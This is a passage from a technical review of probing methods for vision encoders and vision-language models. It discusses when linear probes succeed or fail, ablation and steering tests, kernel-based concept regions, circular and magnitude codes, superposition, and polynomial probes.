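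Sonthalia and colleagues suggest that an encoder ranks images by a property more accurately if its training images varied more in that property, but they did not test this. The way patch vectors are pooled may also matter. Using the same head-pose recordings, Shkolnikov replaced the plain average of DINOv2's patch vectors with a learned weighting that can favour patches showing the face. This raised the explained variance for roll from 5% to 78%. The patch vectors already contained the information, but averaging had mixed it with the background.

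Finding a rank axis can take surprisingly few labelled images. When Sonthalia and colleagues took two face images, one from each end of the age range, and used the difference between their vectors as the axis, the correlation averaged about 0.75. Regression on a similarly small number of labelled images gave a correlation of almost zero, but it did better than this method with more than about a thousand. Axes fitted on two different age datasets each partly worked on the other dataset, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.55, although the axes were far from parallel (cosine 0.36).

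### Grading emeralds with four encoders

The training method may also affect whether a linear or a nonlinear probe does better. Hackett, Thudumu and colleagues (2026) compared four vision transformers of the same size in *Pretraining Objective Matters in Extreme Low-Data FGVC* (fine-grained visual categorisation). One had learned from category labels, one from captions (SigLIP 2), one by self-distillation (DINOv3) and one by masked reconstruction. The task was to sort emeralds into three grades by their visible flaws.

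The researchers held out each image in turn and measured the AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random image in a grade above a random image outside it. Guessing gives 0.5. With logistic regression, the label-trained encoder reached 0.77 and SigLIP 2 reached 0.74, against 0.64 for masked reconstruction and 0.63 for DINOv3. With XGBoost, a nonlinear classifier that adds up many small decision trees, masked reconstruction rose to 0.71 and the label-trained encoder fell to 0.60. Hackett and colleagues conclude that masked reconstruction preserves information about the flaws in a form that is not linearly separable.

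Their data can hardly support this, because there were only 37 images. XGBoost scored 0.69 on vectors of random numbers, nearly as high as on the masked-reconstruction features. With a random forest, another nonlinear classifier, the label-trained encoder again scored higher, at 0.71 against 0.60. Even the best logistic probe graded only 22 stones correctly, one more than a rule that calls every stone "eye-clean". The encoders were also trained on different image collections, so the training method was not the only difference between them.

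The idea is plausible, since He and colleagues' masked autoencoder was far more accurate after retraining than under a linear probe, on a much larger dataset. The researchers in the emerald study also tested the linear probes more directly by editing dark deposits into photographs of the 21 clean stones. The SigLIP 2 probe changed its grade for 38% of the stones. The masked-reconstruction probe changed none of its grades, so it was evidently not responding to the flaws in any consistent way.

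### When a model answers worse than a probe

InternVL3.5 answered the question about the truck's blinkers correctly 50.0% of the time. A probe on the last-token vector, from which the model computes its answer, was right 99.9% of the time. Theodoridis and colleagues call it a cognitive failure when the concept is linearly encoded at the end of the model but the model still gives the wrong answer. They call it a perceptual failure when the concept is not linearly encoded there. The result for the pedestrian's walking direction is close to a perceptual failure, since no last-layer probe exceeded 67%. The result for the bicycle's direction falls between the two.

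The contrast is sharper than it looks, because at this point the model is itself a linear classifier. It multiplies the last vector h by a matrix with one row for each of about 150,000 tokens, and replies with the token that scores highest. If u_L and u_R are the rows for "Left" and "Right", then "Left" beats "Right" when

(u_L − u_R)·h > 0.

In a cognitive failure, a separating plane exists, but the model uses a different one. The error may be as simple as a misplaced threshold. For example, a model that always answers "Left" scores 50%, even if it assigns "Left" a lower probability whenever the right blinker is on.

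Competition between similar tokens can also cause such failures. The researchers fitted a sparse logistic regression to the scores of all the tokens. In many cases it closed most of the gap by using a few variants of the right and wrong answers, such as several spellings of "none". In other cases it found nothing useful or picked unrelated tokens. The comparison also somewhat favours the probes, since each two-answer probe was trained on 800 labelled images of the same kind of scene, while the models were given no examples.

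Shkolnikov's text results have the same weakness. When asked directly for the finger angles, Qwen2.5-VL-3B was wrong by 39.3° on average. Three worked examples reduced the error to 20.0°. Shkolnikov compares this with the best probe's error of 6.1°, but that probe used features from a different model, SigLIP 2. A probe on Qwen's own features had an error of 7.3°, so the gap within one model is still large. But 20.0° is much worse than the roughly 9° error from always guessing the same value, which suggests that the model lacked information about the usual range of the angles as Shkolnikov defined them.

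Fine-tuning on 2,000 labelled images reduced the error of Qwen's text answers to 7.5° and that of another model, Gemma 3 4B, to 6.5°. These errors are about as low as those of the probes on each model's own features. Much of Qwen's improvement could come from learning the typical range, but some must come from the images, because its new answers explained 30% of the variance. Gemma's new answers explained 40%, and the probes explained 44% for Qwen and 51% for Gemma.

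Vompa, Tammet and Vaishnav (2025), in *Beyond the Linear Separability Ceiling*, made the comparison with a kind of puzzle named after the computer scientist Mikhail Bongard. Six images follow an unstated rule, such as "a person is jumping on a motorcycle", and six do not. The model has to decide whether a thirteenth image follows it. For each image, the researchers averaged the patch vectors from the vision encoder and scaled the result to length 1. They then averaged the six positive vectors into c₊ and the six negative ones into c₋, and assigned the new image v to whichever average had the higher cosine with it. This is a linear rule, which answers "follows the rule" if

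v·(c₊/‖c₊‖ − c₋/‖c₋‖) > 0.

They call the rule's accuracy over all the puzzles the linear separability ceiling. They compared it with the accuracy of the model's own answers under eight prompt formats, which varied the order of the images and whether the model reasoned step by step. These are the results, in per cent, on Bongard OpenWorld, a set of 500 test puzzles made of photographs.

| Model | Ceiling | Model's answers, worst to best format |
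|---|---|---|
| Phi 3.5 (4B) | 84.0 | 52.4–80.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 89.8 | 50.2–83.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 87.8 | 51.2–92.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.6 | 54.6–93.2 |
| Pixtral 12B | 76.0 | 62.4–84.2 |
| InternVL3 14B | 70.2 | 55.8–80.6 |
| InternVL3 78B | 75.6 | 64.4–88.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 86.8 | 89.2–93.6 |

Qwen2.5-VL 72B was above the ceiling in every puzzle format, Phi 3.5 and Gemma 3 4B were below it in every format, and the other five models were above it in some formats and below it in others. Puzzles about human actions were harder, with four of the eight models never passing the ceiling and only Qwen2.5-VL 72B always passing it. Vompa and colleagues describe a pervasive gap between what the features contain and what the models do with them. The table supports this for many prompts but also shows that a better prompt could often close the gap.

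"Ceiling" is a misleading name for this score because a model can exceed it. A classifier built from twelve averaged images is not the best possible linear classifier, and a model is not limited to separating concepts with a plane. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions with pictures, Phi 3.5 scored 87%, while a similar linear baseline scored 46%.

The models that passed the ceiling seem to have done so in different ways. In Pixtral, the accuracy of the linear rule rose from 76% on the encoder's features to 88% on the image vectors at the end of the language model, so the language model's layers had made the vectors easier to separate linearly. In Qwen2.5-VL 72B, the rule's accuracy fell from 87% to 75%, yet over 93% of the model's answers were correct. Vompa and colleagues infer that this model reaches its answers by nonlinear computation.

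Training could also raise a model's accuracy above the ceiling. The researchers added 100 learned vectors after the puzzle without changing the model's weights. These vectors cannot alter how the model represents the images, because each token in these models receives information only from earlier ones. Phi's accuracy on OpenWorld still rose from 59% to 94% in the same prompt format. On the human-action puzzles, the method reached only 63%, below the ceiling of 72%, and the researchers had to adapt the model's weights to reach 79%.

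They also tried an extra training objective that pulls each image vector at the end of the language model towards the average of its class. On OpenWorld, this raised the linear rule's accuracy on those vectors from 75% to 94%, but the accuracy of the model's answers rose only from 92% to 96%. The objective also hurt Phi's performance on ScienceQA, where its score after training on the human-action puzzles fell to 74% with the objective and to 80% without it.

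According to the current version of the paper, newer software libraries markedly improve Gemma's results, so its scores in the table are probably too low. The gap persists in some newer models. In the driving study, Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL answered every blinker question correctly at 5 metres, but InternVL3.5 performed at chance. These models are small, so the result is weak evidence about much larger ones.

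### Changing the features to test for use

Even when a probe's predictions match a model's, the model may not use the information the probe uses. Suppose a layer produces two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the next layer computes its output from x₁ alone. A probe can predict a concept perfectly from x₂, yet changing x₂ would not affect the model's output. To test whether the model depends on a feature, researchers have to change the feature, run the rest of the network, and check whether the output changes.

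One such test removes a direction. If ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, each feature vector h becomes

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Yanai Elazar and colleagues used this approach on language models, removing the directions a probe had found and measuring how much performance dropped. Removing features can affect the probe much more than the model, or the reverse. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), removing the internal features that fed a probe lowered its concept scores but left most of the generated text unchanged. Removing features that fed the next word changed that word in at least 92% of cases and hardly affected the probe.

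What researchers measure after removing a probe's direction is critical. *From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) probed a vision transformer trained only to classify photographs. A linear probe predicted the distance to each patch of an indoor scene with an average error of 0.88 metres, compared with about 1.1 metres when the transformer's weights were untrained. Removing the probe's direction raised the error by 49–165%, depending on the layer, while removing random directions made little difference in most layers.

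This follows largely from arithmetic, so it is not strong evidence that the direction matters. The probe computes w·h + b. After the removal, w·h′ is zero, so the probe predicts the same distance b for every patch, and its error has to rise if it had learned anything useful. A random direction in 768 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to w, so removing it has to change the probe's predictions little. Sanghavi did not measure whether the model's classifications changed, which would have shown whether the model uses depth.

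In a second experiment, Sanghavi took 20 pairs of images with very different depths and copied only the depth component from one image to the other. Probes still detected 76% of the change one layer after a swap in a middle layer, but less than 5% two layers after a swap in an early layer. Some of the depth signal therefore reaches later layers, though this experiment again measured the effect on probes, not on the model's output.

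Removing a probe's direction may also leave the concept decodable. Take the two classes used to illustrate Fisher's discriminant, whose averages differ by (2, 0) and whose covariance matrix has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). If the points in each class follow a normal distribution, the best linear rule has weights proportional to (5, −4) and classifies 77% of points correctly. Removing that direction leaves only the perpendicular one, (4, 5). The averages still differ along it, so a new probe would be right 58% of the time. Removing the direction (1, 0), which joins the two averages, would erase the difference between them.

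*Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a case in sequence models where removing the probe's direction affected performance but did not erase the concept. An unchanged output after removal is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores the concept, since the model may still use the concept through another direction. Researchers should fit a new probe after the removal to see how much of the concept is left. If the output does change, the cause may be the loss of another concept that shares the direction.

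Another method replaces a whole patch vector with the corresponding one from another image. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, did this in a 12-layer vision transformer they had trained to count from one to ten black squares and rectangles, which it did perfectly on held-out images. In one example, the first image contained a square and a rectangle, and the second contained only the square. They replaced the square's patch vector in a middle layer of the second run with the corresponding vector from the first. The model's answer for the second image changed from 1 to 2, even though the patch showed the same square in both images.

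The square's vector must have contained some information about the rest of the image, and later layers used it. But linear probes predicted the count poorly from object patches in these layers. In the final layers, the probes were over 90% accurate on object patches, but swapping the patches no longer changed the answer. This is partly because the model computes its answer from the class token, so a patch vector cannot affect the answer after the last attention step.

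The class token showed a similar mismatch. Probes could read the count from it with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but swapping the token changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang suggest that in the layers between, attention is still adding information from the patches, which would override the effect of the swap.

The experiment shows that the places where a probe scores highly can differ from the places that affect the output, even in a model trained for the concept being probed. The test was narrow, using artificial shapes, one trained model and 20 pairs of images. In images with more objects, swaps often moved the answer towards the other image's count without reaching it. Because the researchers swapped whole vectors, they cannot tell which direction within a vector carried the count.

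Theodoridis and colleagues tested particular directions by steering, which means shifting features along them. They asked each model to describe an image, added a multiple of the probe's weight vector to the features in the language model, and checked whether the description changed as intended. After a shift from "person" to "no person", for example, Ovis2.5 described the same road, barn and cornfields but no longer mentioned the pedestrian. Steering succeeded in 94–100% of valid cases for presence and 88–100% for the side of the road. It worked less well for orientation, as expected from the low probe scores for that concept.

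These rates are generous because the researchers tried five strengths for each image, counted a success if any of them worked, and left out images whose original description did not mention the concept. A large shift may also push the features outside their normal range, so a direction can change the output even if the model does not rely on it for ordinary images.

DriveFusionQA, a model fine-tuned for driving, showed the clearest failure. A last-layer probe predicted the number of pedestrians with 82% accuracy, but shifting activations along the count direction changed the description in only 3 of 38 cases. The model often produced a stock sentence about the car driving forward. Fine-tuning may have weakened the link between the count and the text, or the researchers may have shifted activations at the wrong layer, since they did not search for the best one.

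## Concepts that are encoded but that no plane separates

A concept can determine where an image's vector lies even if no plane separates the positives from the negatives. The positives may form scattered clusters, lie on a curve, differ from the negatives only in magnitude, share dimensions with too many other concepts, or gather around landmarks. In the driving study, no linear probe could reliably classify which way a pedestrian was walking, but the network may still have learned the concept. Researchers commonly take such a result to mean that it has not. *FastCAV* (2025), a method for computing concept vectors quickly, adopts this interpretation and credits it to Kim and colleagues.

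### Striped animals in scattered clusters

Tigers and zebras have stripes, while lions and cows do not. Crabbé and van der Schaar use these four animals to show that a network can separate every category without making "striped" separable.

Suppose the last layer before the output produces just two numbers. The first is +1 for a cat and −1 for a hoofed animal. The second is +1 for a savanna background and −1 for any other. If every animal appears in its usual surroundings, the four categories form tight clusters at the corners of a square:

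| | Savanna (+1) | Elsewhere (−1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cat (+1) | lion | tiger |
| Hoofed (−1) | zebra | cow |

The output layer can name the animal by taking the dot product of the image's vector with each of the four corners and choosing the highest score. An image at the tiger's corner scores 2 for "tiger", 0 for "lion" and "cow", and −2 for "zebra". The network therefore names every animal correctly. But the two striped animals, the tiger and the zebra, are at opposite corners, as in the XOR square, so no line separates them from the other two.

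A third dimension could make "striped" separable, as with XOR. Scattered clusters are therefore mainly a problem when a layer has few dimensions relative to the number of clusters, or when the clusters are wide.

### Concept Activation Regions

In 2022, Crabbé and van der Schaar replaced the separating plane with a region of any shape. They count a concept as encoded if some parts of the feature space contain mostly positive examples and others mostly negative ones, with nearby vectors usually in the same part. The mostly positive parts form the concept activation region, which for "striped" could be two separate patches, one around the tigers and one around the zebras.

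They find the region with a kernel SVM. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two vectors are, and their main choice was the Gaussian kernel:

κ(h, h′) = exp(−(γ‖h − h′‖)²).

Its value is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by γ. The score of a new vector h is

s(h) = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢκ(h, hᵢ) + b,

where yᵢ is +1 or −1 and the weight αᵢ is zero for every training example that is not a support vector. Each support vector pushes the score towards its own label, and the nearest ones push hardest. Mathematically, this is still a linear classifier, but in a much larger feature space that the program never has to compute. A flat boundary there can be a curved or closed one in the original space.

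Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the method on three networks, one each for MNIST digits, heartbeat recordings and photographs of 200 bird species. The MNIST concepts were loop, vertical line, horizontal line and curvature, and the 112 bird concepts included wing colours. They fitted the classifiers for each concept on 200 positives and 200 negatives and tested them on a balanced set of 100 examples. The kernel SVM was more accurate than a linear classifier, especially in the later layers.

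They then compared two scores for each pair of category and concept. Their own score, TCAR, is the share of the category's examples that fall inside the concept's region. TCAV, an older score from Kim and colleagues, measures how often a step along the concept vector raises the model's output for the category. The table gives the correlation of each score with the true share of the category's examples that show the concept.

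| Data | TCAR (region) | TCAV (direction) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

TCAV, for instance, linked American crows with yellow wings and missed the curvature of the digit 2.

These correlations exaggerate the benefit of a curved boundary. The standard is a share of examples, which TCAR estimates directly, whereas TCAV measures how the network's output responds to a change. A fairer comparison would count the examples on the positive side of the plane.

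The MNIST result also depends on how the researchers labelled the concepts. Every 0, 2, 6, 8 and 9 counts as having a loop, however someone wrote it, so "loop" is just a group of five digits. A classifier that can enclose each digit's cluster would do about as well on a random group of digits. Planes can't separate every such group, because the layer used for the scores has only five dimensions. Even if each digit's cluster shrank to a single point, Cover's formula gives only 764 of the 1,024 ways to divide the ten points into two groups as separable by a plane. The kernel SVM's success therefore shows that the network separates digits, as its training required, but is little evidence of whether it represents loops as such.

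The last layer before the output in the bird network has 2,048 dimensions, so a plane can separate 400 examples there under any labelling if they are in general position. A low score for the linear classifier would then mean that its plane did not generalize to new images, possibly because there was too little data rather than because of the shape of the classes. On a second bird network, a ResNet-50, the gap was small, with the kernel SVM at 89% and the linear classifier at 87%, each with an uncertainty of one point.

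Later work has tried several ways to avoid the limits of a flat boundary. *Concept Gradient* (Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2022) lets the concept direction vary from image to image by using the slope of a nonlinear concept function at each point. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) compares pairs of clearly distinct concepts, for which separation is more plausible. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) tested how stable the regions are in CLIP and in LLaVA, a vision-language model. For "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" at one CLIP layer, the variance between runs followed 2.91/N + 0.017, where N is the number of random examples. The variance falls from about 0.046 with 100 examples to 0.020 with 1,000, and adding more examples reduces it only slightly further.

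### Circles and magnitudes

Hue has no beginning or end, and some image models arrange hues in a closed loop. *Color encoding in Latent Space of Stable Diffusion Models* (2025) examined the internal vectors of the image generator Stable Diffusion. In the plane of the second and third principal components, a vector's angle followed the hue of the image, with a circular correlation of −0.69. (The correlation is negative because the angle runs in the opposite direction to hue.) *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) computed vectors for 100 hues and found a closed but uneven loop, with the greens bunched together.

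A straight line can cut off any single arc of a circle, so "red" is linearly separable from the other hues even when the hues form a loop. No straight line separates "red or green" from "yellow or blue", because colours from the two pairs alternate around the circle.

Orientation is a more natural example. Suppose a layer represents a curve's orientation θ by two numbers, cos θ and sin θ. The concept "upright or upside down" is true at 90° and 270° and false at 0° and 180°, so the positives and negatives again alternate around the circle, and no line separates them. Adding cos 2θ and sin 2θ would make the concept separable, because both have the same value at θ and θ + 180°.

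In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun found such additional components in InceptionV1, an older convolutional network. These components explain why some of its curve-detecting neurons repeat their response every 180° instead of every 360°. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, the network has in effect computed the nonlinear feature a linear probe would otherwise lack.

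The same work decomposed the vectors of DINOv3 into 32,000 concepts, most of which extended over two to four dimensions. In the basic version of the method, a concept counts as present when its part of the vector is long. If those parts point in all directions around the origin, the geometry is that of the disc in the square, and no plane in those dimensions separates presence from absence. A plane may still separate them if the parts all point roughly the same way.

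A single axis can also encode two concepts, one in the sign and one in the magnitude. Suppose an encoder places images at −3, −1, +1 and +3, where the sign encodes whether the object is on the left or the right, and the magnitude encodes whether it is small (1) or large (3). A threshold at 0 separates left from right perfectly. No threshold separates large from small, because the large objects lie on both sides of the small ones, and the best threshold is right for three of the four positions. Squaring the number gives 1 for small objects and 9 for large ones, so a threshold on the square does separate them. A researcher who tried only linear probes would conclude that this axis represents only left and right.

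*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) found magnitude coding in small networks that memorise a sequence and repeat it. The networks stored each item at a different scale, like the layers of an onion, so every direction crossed several layers. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 hidden units, learned only this solution. Larger ones gave each position in the sequence its own linear subspace, which suggests that a shortage of dimensions encourages magnitude coding.

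Object categories in image classifiers seem to be encoded differently, mainly by direction. *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (2026) replaced the magnitudes inside four classifiers with generic values, and the classifiers remained accurate. Randomising the signs or phases (angles) reduced accuracy to chance. The final linear layer may explain this, since it favours a code based on direction, but only for concepts that the network has to output.

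The best-known circles are in language models, and researchers dispute what they mean. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found circular arrangements of weekdays and months, and showed that two models use them for calendar arithmetic. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) re-examines the weekday circle and favours seven separate spokes. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) argues that many linear features can together produce a circle, and gives twelve month-related features as an example. Even on a true circle, a line can separate any one weekday from the rest, so each day would be linearly separable on either account.

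### More concepts than dimensions

A linear probe can also fail when the representation is a linear sum of concept directions. This can happen under superposition, when there are more concepts than dimensions and their directions have to overlap. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes linear representation from linear accessibility. If z lists the strength of each concept and the columns of W are the concept directions, the feature vector is y = Wz, but there may be no weighted sum of y's entries that recovers a given entry of z.

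Take three concepts in two dimensions, with directions (1, 0) for grass, (0, 1) for water and (0.6, 0.6) for stripes. If an image shows at most two of them, there are seven possibilities:

| Concepts present | Feature vector |
|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) |
| grass | (1, 0) |
| water | (0, 1) |
| grass and water | (1, 1) |
| stripes | (0.6, 0.6) |
| stripes and grass | (1.6, 0.6) |
| stripes and water | (0.6, 1.6) |

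The seven vectors are all different, so a lookup table would identify the concepts without error. But the vector for stripes alone lies on the segment between the vectors for "none" and "grass and water", inside the convex hull of the images without stripes, so no line separates the striped images from the others.

Suppose that grass and water never appear together in the images used to fit and test the probe. The rule "striped if the two numbers add up to more than 1.1" then classifies the other six vectors correctly. But an unstriped image with both grass and water gives a sum of 2, so the probe wrongly classifies it as striped.

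The lookup table works because few concepts are present at once. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, exploits the same condition by searching for the smallest set of concepts that explains a vector. Barin-Pacela and colleagues compare the dimensions needed when n concepts exist and k of them are present:

nonlinear recovery: about k ln(n/k)
linear recovery: about (k²/ln k) ln(n/k).

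For a million concepts with 100 present, these give about 920 and 20,000 dimensions. A typical language model's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for the first but not the second. Both figures are rough because the theory doesn't specify the constant factors, which are set to one here.

The researchers built artificial vectors from up to 10,000 concepts, giving each concept that was present a random strength between 0 and 1. The task was to decide whether the first concept's strength exceeded 0.5, and the test used combinations of concepts left out of the training data. A step-by-step search that was given the true concept directions was about 97% accurate regardless of the number of concepts, so the vectors contained the information. When the search also had to learn the directions from data, it reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With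 many more concepts, it no longer learned the directions well and was less accurate than the probe.

A sparse autoencoder, a popular tool for this task, is a network that turns each feature vector into a long list of numbers, most of them zero, then rebuilds the vector from learned directions, one for each entry. On unseen combinations, using these lists gave no consistent advantage over a linear probe on the original vectors.

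Two versions of the paper by Barin-Pacela and colleagues disagree about why the autoencoders fail. The conference abstract attributes the failure to the encoder, which computes the list in a single pass tuned to the training combinations. The abstract also reports that replacing that pass with a fresh search for each example helps substantially, even with the autoencoder's own directions. The revised full text reports that the same replacement does not close the gap, because the learned directions are badly wrong. The cause is therefore unsettled, though both versions agree that linear probes are insufficient.

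The tests on real models provide less evidence about this failure because they withheld no combinations. On text from eight datasets, using vectors from the language model Gemma 2 2B, the search was 95.8% accurate and a linear probe 95.6%.

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) addresses the question more directly for image encoders. It compared linear probes with two-layer networks while varying the share of property combinations in the training images. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

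| Encoder | Linear, 25% of combinations | Two-layer, 25% | Linear, 93% of combinations | Two-layer, 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on labels | 59 | 55 | 79 | 82 |
| ResNet-50, DINO | 60 | 67 | 80 | 92 |
| Large vision transformer, DINO | 68 | 70 | 86 | 95 |
| Large vision transformer, CLIP | 61 | 64 | 76 | 84 |

When most combinations were available for training, the DINO features clearly contained information that the linear probes missed. Superposition could produce this gap, but so could scattered clusters or curves. The two-layer networks lost much of their advantage when they were trained on few combinations, so a flexible probe can still make the grass-and-water error.

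### Nearness to landmarks

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel et al., ICLR 2026) proposes that concepts in DINOv2 are landmarks rather than directions. Fel and colleagues first used a sparse autoencoder to describe DINOv2's patch vectors as sums of a few directions out of 32,000. These directions overlapped more than they would if the model packed them as far apart as possible. Within single images, the patch vectors also followed smooth paths between a few extreme points.

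Under the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis, a patch vector is a sum of several parts, each a weighted average of landmarks of one kind. For a patch on a rabbit, the parts might be an average with most of its weight on the rabbit landmark, an average of position landmarks such as left and right, and an average of the foreground and background landmarks. The name comes from the Minkowski sum, the set of all vectors made by adding one member from each of several sets.

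If we take only the animal part and place rabbit, fox and deer at the corners of a triangle, a line can cut off the rabbit's corner, so "mostly rabbit" is separable. No line can separate "mostly one animal, whichever it is", because its positives lie near all three corners and the even mixtures in the middle lie inside their convex hull. A linear score also partly misdescribes "mostly rabbit", because it keeps rising beyond the corner, where no image's vector lies, whereas nearness to the rabbit landmark is greatest at the corner.

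Fel and colleagues derive this geometry from attention. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, which lies in their convex hull. The layer adds the outputs of its heads, giving a point in the Minkowski sum of these hulls. The derivation leaves out the rest of the transformer layer, which adds the result to the earlier vector and applies an MLP. The averaged vectors also come from the image being processed, so the derivation does not show that different images share the same landmarks.

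Fel and colleagues present the idea as a working hypothesis, and the experimental evidence for it is preliminary. About ten landmarks per image reproduced the patch vectors at least as well as the sparse autoencoder did, and the landmark weights fell into blocks, as the hypothesis predicts. Straight lines between patch vectors left the region that real patches occupy, while paths through neighbouring patches stayed within it. Many curved arrangements would produce that last result too. Fel and colleagues also prove that different sets of landmarks can generate the same Minkowski sum, so one cannot tell from the final vectors alone which set a model uses.

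### Whether a flexible probe computes the concept itself

A kernel SVM or a small network can detect concepts that no plane separates, but it may compute them from other information. A large enough network trained on raw pixels could recognise tigers, but this would not show that pixels represent tigers. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) gives this risk as a reason for using linear probes. In its preliminary tests, nonlinear probes raised accuracy without changing the conclusions.

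Suppose an encoder uses one number for the side of the image on which a truck's blinker flashes and another for whether the truck faces towards the camera or away from it. "The truck's own left blinker is on" is then an XOR of the two. A probe that can multiply the numbers will find this concept even if nothing in the network combines them. Linear probes can also add computation, since they find "left and dark" by summing two numbers, whether or not the network does. The dispute is therefore about how much computation a probe may contribute before its success stops being evidence about the encoder.

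Testing a probe on held-out images can show whether it has only memorised its training labels. With a narrow enough Gaussian kernel, an SVM can fit any labelling of distinct points, so its accuracy on the training images is not evidence that a concept is encoded. Crabbé and van der Schaar found that a Matérn kernel was perfect on the training images but less accurate than the Gaussian on new ones. However, a probe that has learned to compute the truck's left from two other features will pass a held-out test, because its rule is also correct for new images.

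Another reply is to limit the probe's capacity. *Probing Low-Level Acoustic Attribute Encoding in CLAP Audio Embeddings* (2026) compared a linear probe (513 parameters), a network (about 32,900 parameters) and a kernel method, and treated the performance gap between the first two as a measure of nonlinear encoding. Researchers can use control tasks to check how much of such a gap comes from memorisation. Often there is no gap. In *MedProb* (2026), which probed vision-language models on medical questions, replacing the linear probe with a small network changed average accuracy from 81.4% to 81.6% in one model and from 81.3% to 80.9% in another.

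In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) try to derive which nonlinear probes are legitimate. They start from the last layer before the output, where the coordinates are partly arbitrary. Replacing the vector h with Ah + c, where A is an invertible matrix, changes no output if the output weights are adjusted to match. Lee and Kondor prove that, under standard conditions, two models with identical outputs have final vectors related in exactly this way. A claim about what the vector contains should not depend on which version a researcher has. So if a family of probes can compute a score from h, it should also be able to compute that score from Ah + c.

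They also require the family to be shallow, which they define as containing only weighted sums of a fixed, finite list of functions. They prove that the only families that meet both conditions are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Degree 1 gives the linear probes. Degree 2 adds squares and products of pairs, which is enough for the striped animals (cat times savanna), the magnitude example (the square) and the disc. The seven vectors in the grass-and-water table need degree 3.

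In a test with two hidden values embedded in 64 dimensions, a linear probe scored 50.1% on their XOR and a quadratic one 100%. But a full quadratic probe on 768 numbers has 296,065 coefficients, enough by Cover's count to fit half of all possible labellings of about 592,000 images in general position. Lee and Kondor therefore favour adding a single product of two linear scores to a linear probe, which takes about 2,300 coefficients. They tested this on subject–verb agreement in number, using scores from linear probes on three language models. The AUC was 0.73–0.76 for a linear rule, 0.82–0.87 for a full quadratic one and 0.90–0.96 for the single product. The full quadratic rule was nearly perfect on its training data, a sign of overfitting.

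The theorem depends heavily on the definition of "shallow". A small network with a trainable first layer is also unaffected by a change of coordinates, and is excluded only because the definition requires a fixed list of functions. The Gaussian kernel, by contrast, does fail the coordinate test, because its results change when the space is stretched, though not when it is rotated. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that the symmetry is exact only at the final layer, and most probing is done on earlier layers. The theorem also doesn't settle the original objection, because a quadratic probe would still find the truck's left blinker in a network that never computes it. It does let a researcher state the result exactly, by saying that the concept is a quadratic function of the vector.

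### Reading a failed linear probe

When a linear probe fails and a kernel SVM or small network succeeds on held-out images, the vectors contain information that predicts the concept, but a plane may still be able to separate it. A linear program can check whether a plane separates the training images. If one does, the linear probe may have failed on new images because it had too few examples or a poorly chosen regularization penalty. The first things to try would then be more training images or fewer components.

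Flexible probes need the untrained baseline as much as linear probes do, and raw pixels are a useful second baseline. Relabelling can also help. In the truck example, the linear probe fails when the labels give the side of the truck the blinker is on, but it would succeed if they gave the side of the image. Those labels would also describe the encoder more accurately.

Later layers offer stronger evidence. If a concept becomes linearly decodable in a later layer using only the same vectors, with no new information from other patches, the network itself has performed the nonlinear step. If the concept never becomes linearly decodable, the information may be present but unused.

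When linear and nonlinear probes both fail, the evidence that a concept is absent is stronger but still inconclusive. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) looked for spatial relations, such as "left of", in the vector that CLIP's text encoder uses to summarise a caption. On the study's scale, a small nonlinear network scored 0.21 in an early layer, about the same as its 0.22 on a list of the caption's words. Its advantage over the linear probe disappeared by layer 10. A linear probe on the word list scored 0.36, higher than either probe at any layer. The paper concludes that the encoder loses the relation rather than hiding it in a nonlinear form. The comparison with the word list makes this persuasive, because it shows that the labels could be predicted and that the more flexible probe was not always better.

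*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes experiments that steered a language model to perform certain tasks by adding vectors to its activations. In ten cases, steering worked although two simple decoders could not read the answer from the activations. A two-layer network recovered the answer in five of them. In the other five, every decoder failed, yet steering succeeded 46–90% of the time. The model may compute those answers only in later layers, so the activations could lack the answer and still contain everything needed to produce it.

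A probe can also fail because of the choice of vector, as when averaging the patches hid which side the lit blinker was on. A concept is certain to be missing from the vectors only if two images with different labels have exactly the same vector, since no function can then tell them apart. Researchers can check for near-identical vectors by comparing pairs of images that differ only in the concept. If the vectors in each pair differ far less than the encoder's vectors usually differ between images, even a very flexible probe will have little difference to detect.

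## When a separating plane does not show how the representation is organised

A linear probe can mislead even when it succeeds. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, argue that a probe may read an object's position equally well from two different kinds of encoder. In one, the feature vectors differ between images mainly because the object's position differs. In the other, they differ mostly for other reasons, and position is one of many quantities that a weighted sum of the features can reproduce. Because probe accuracy may not distinguish the two, the researchers propose three further measurements.

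### Linear readouts from random features

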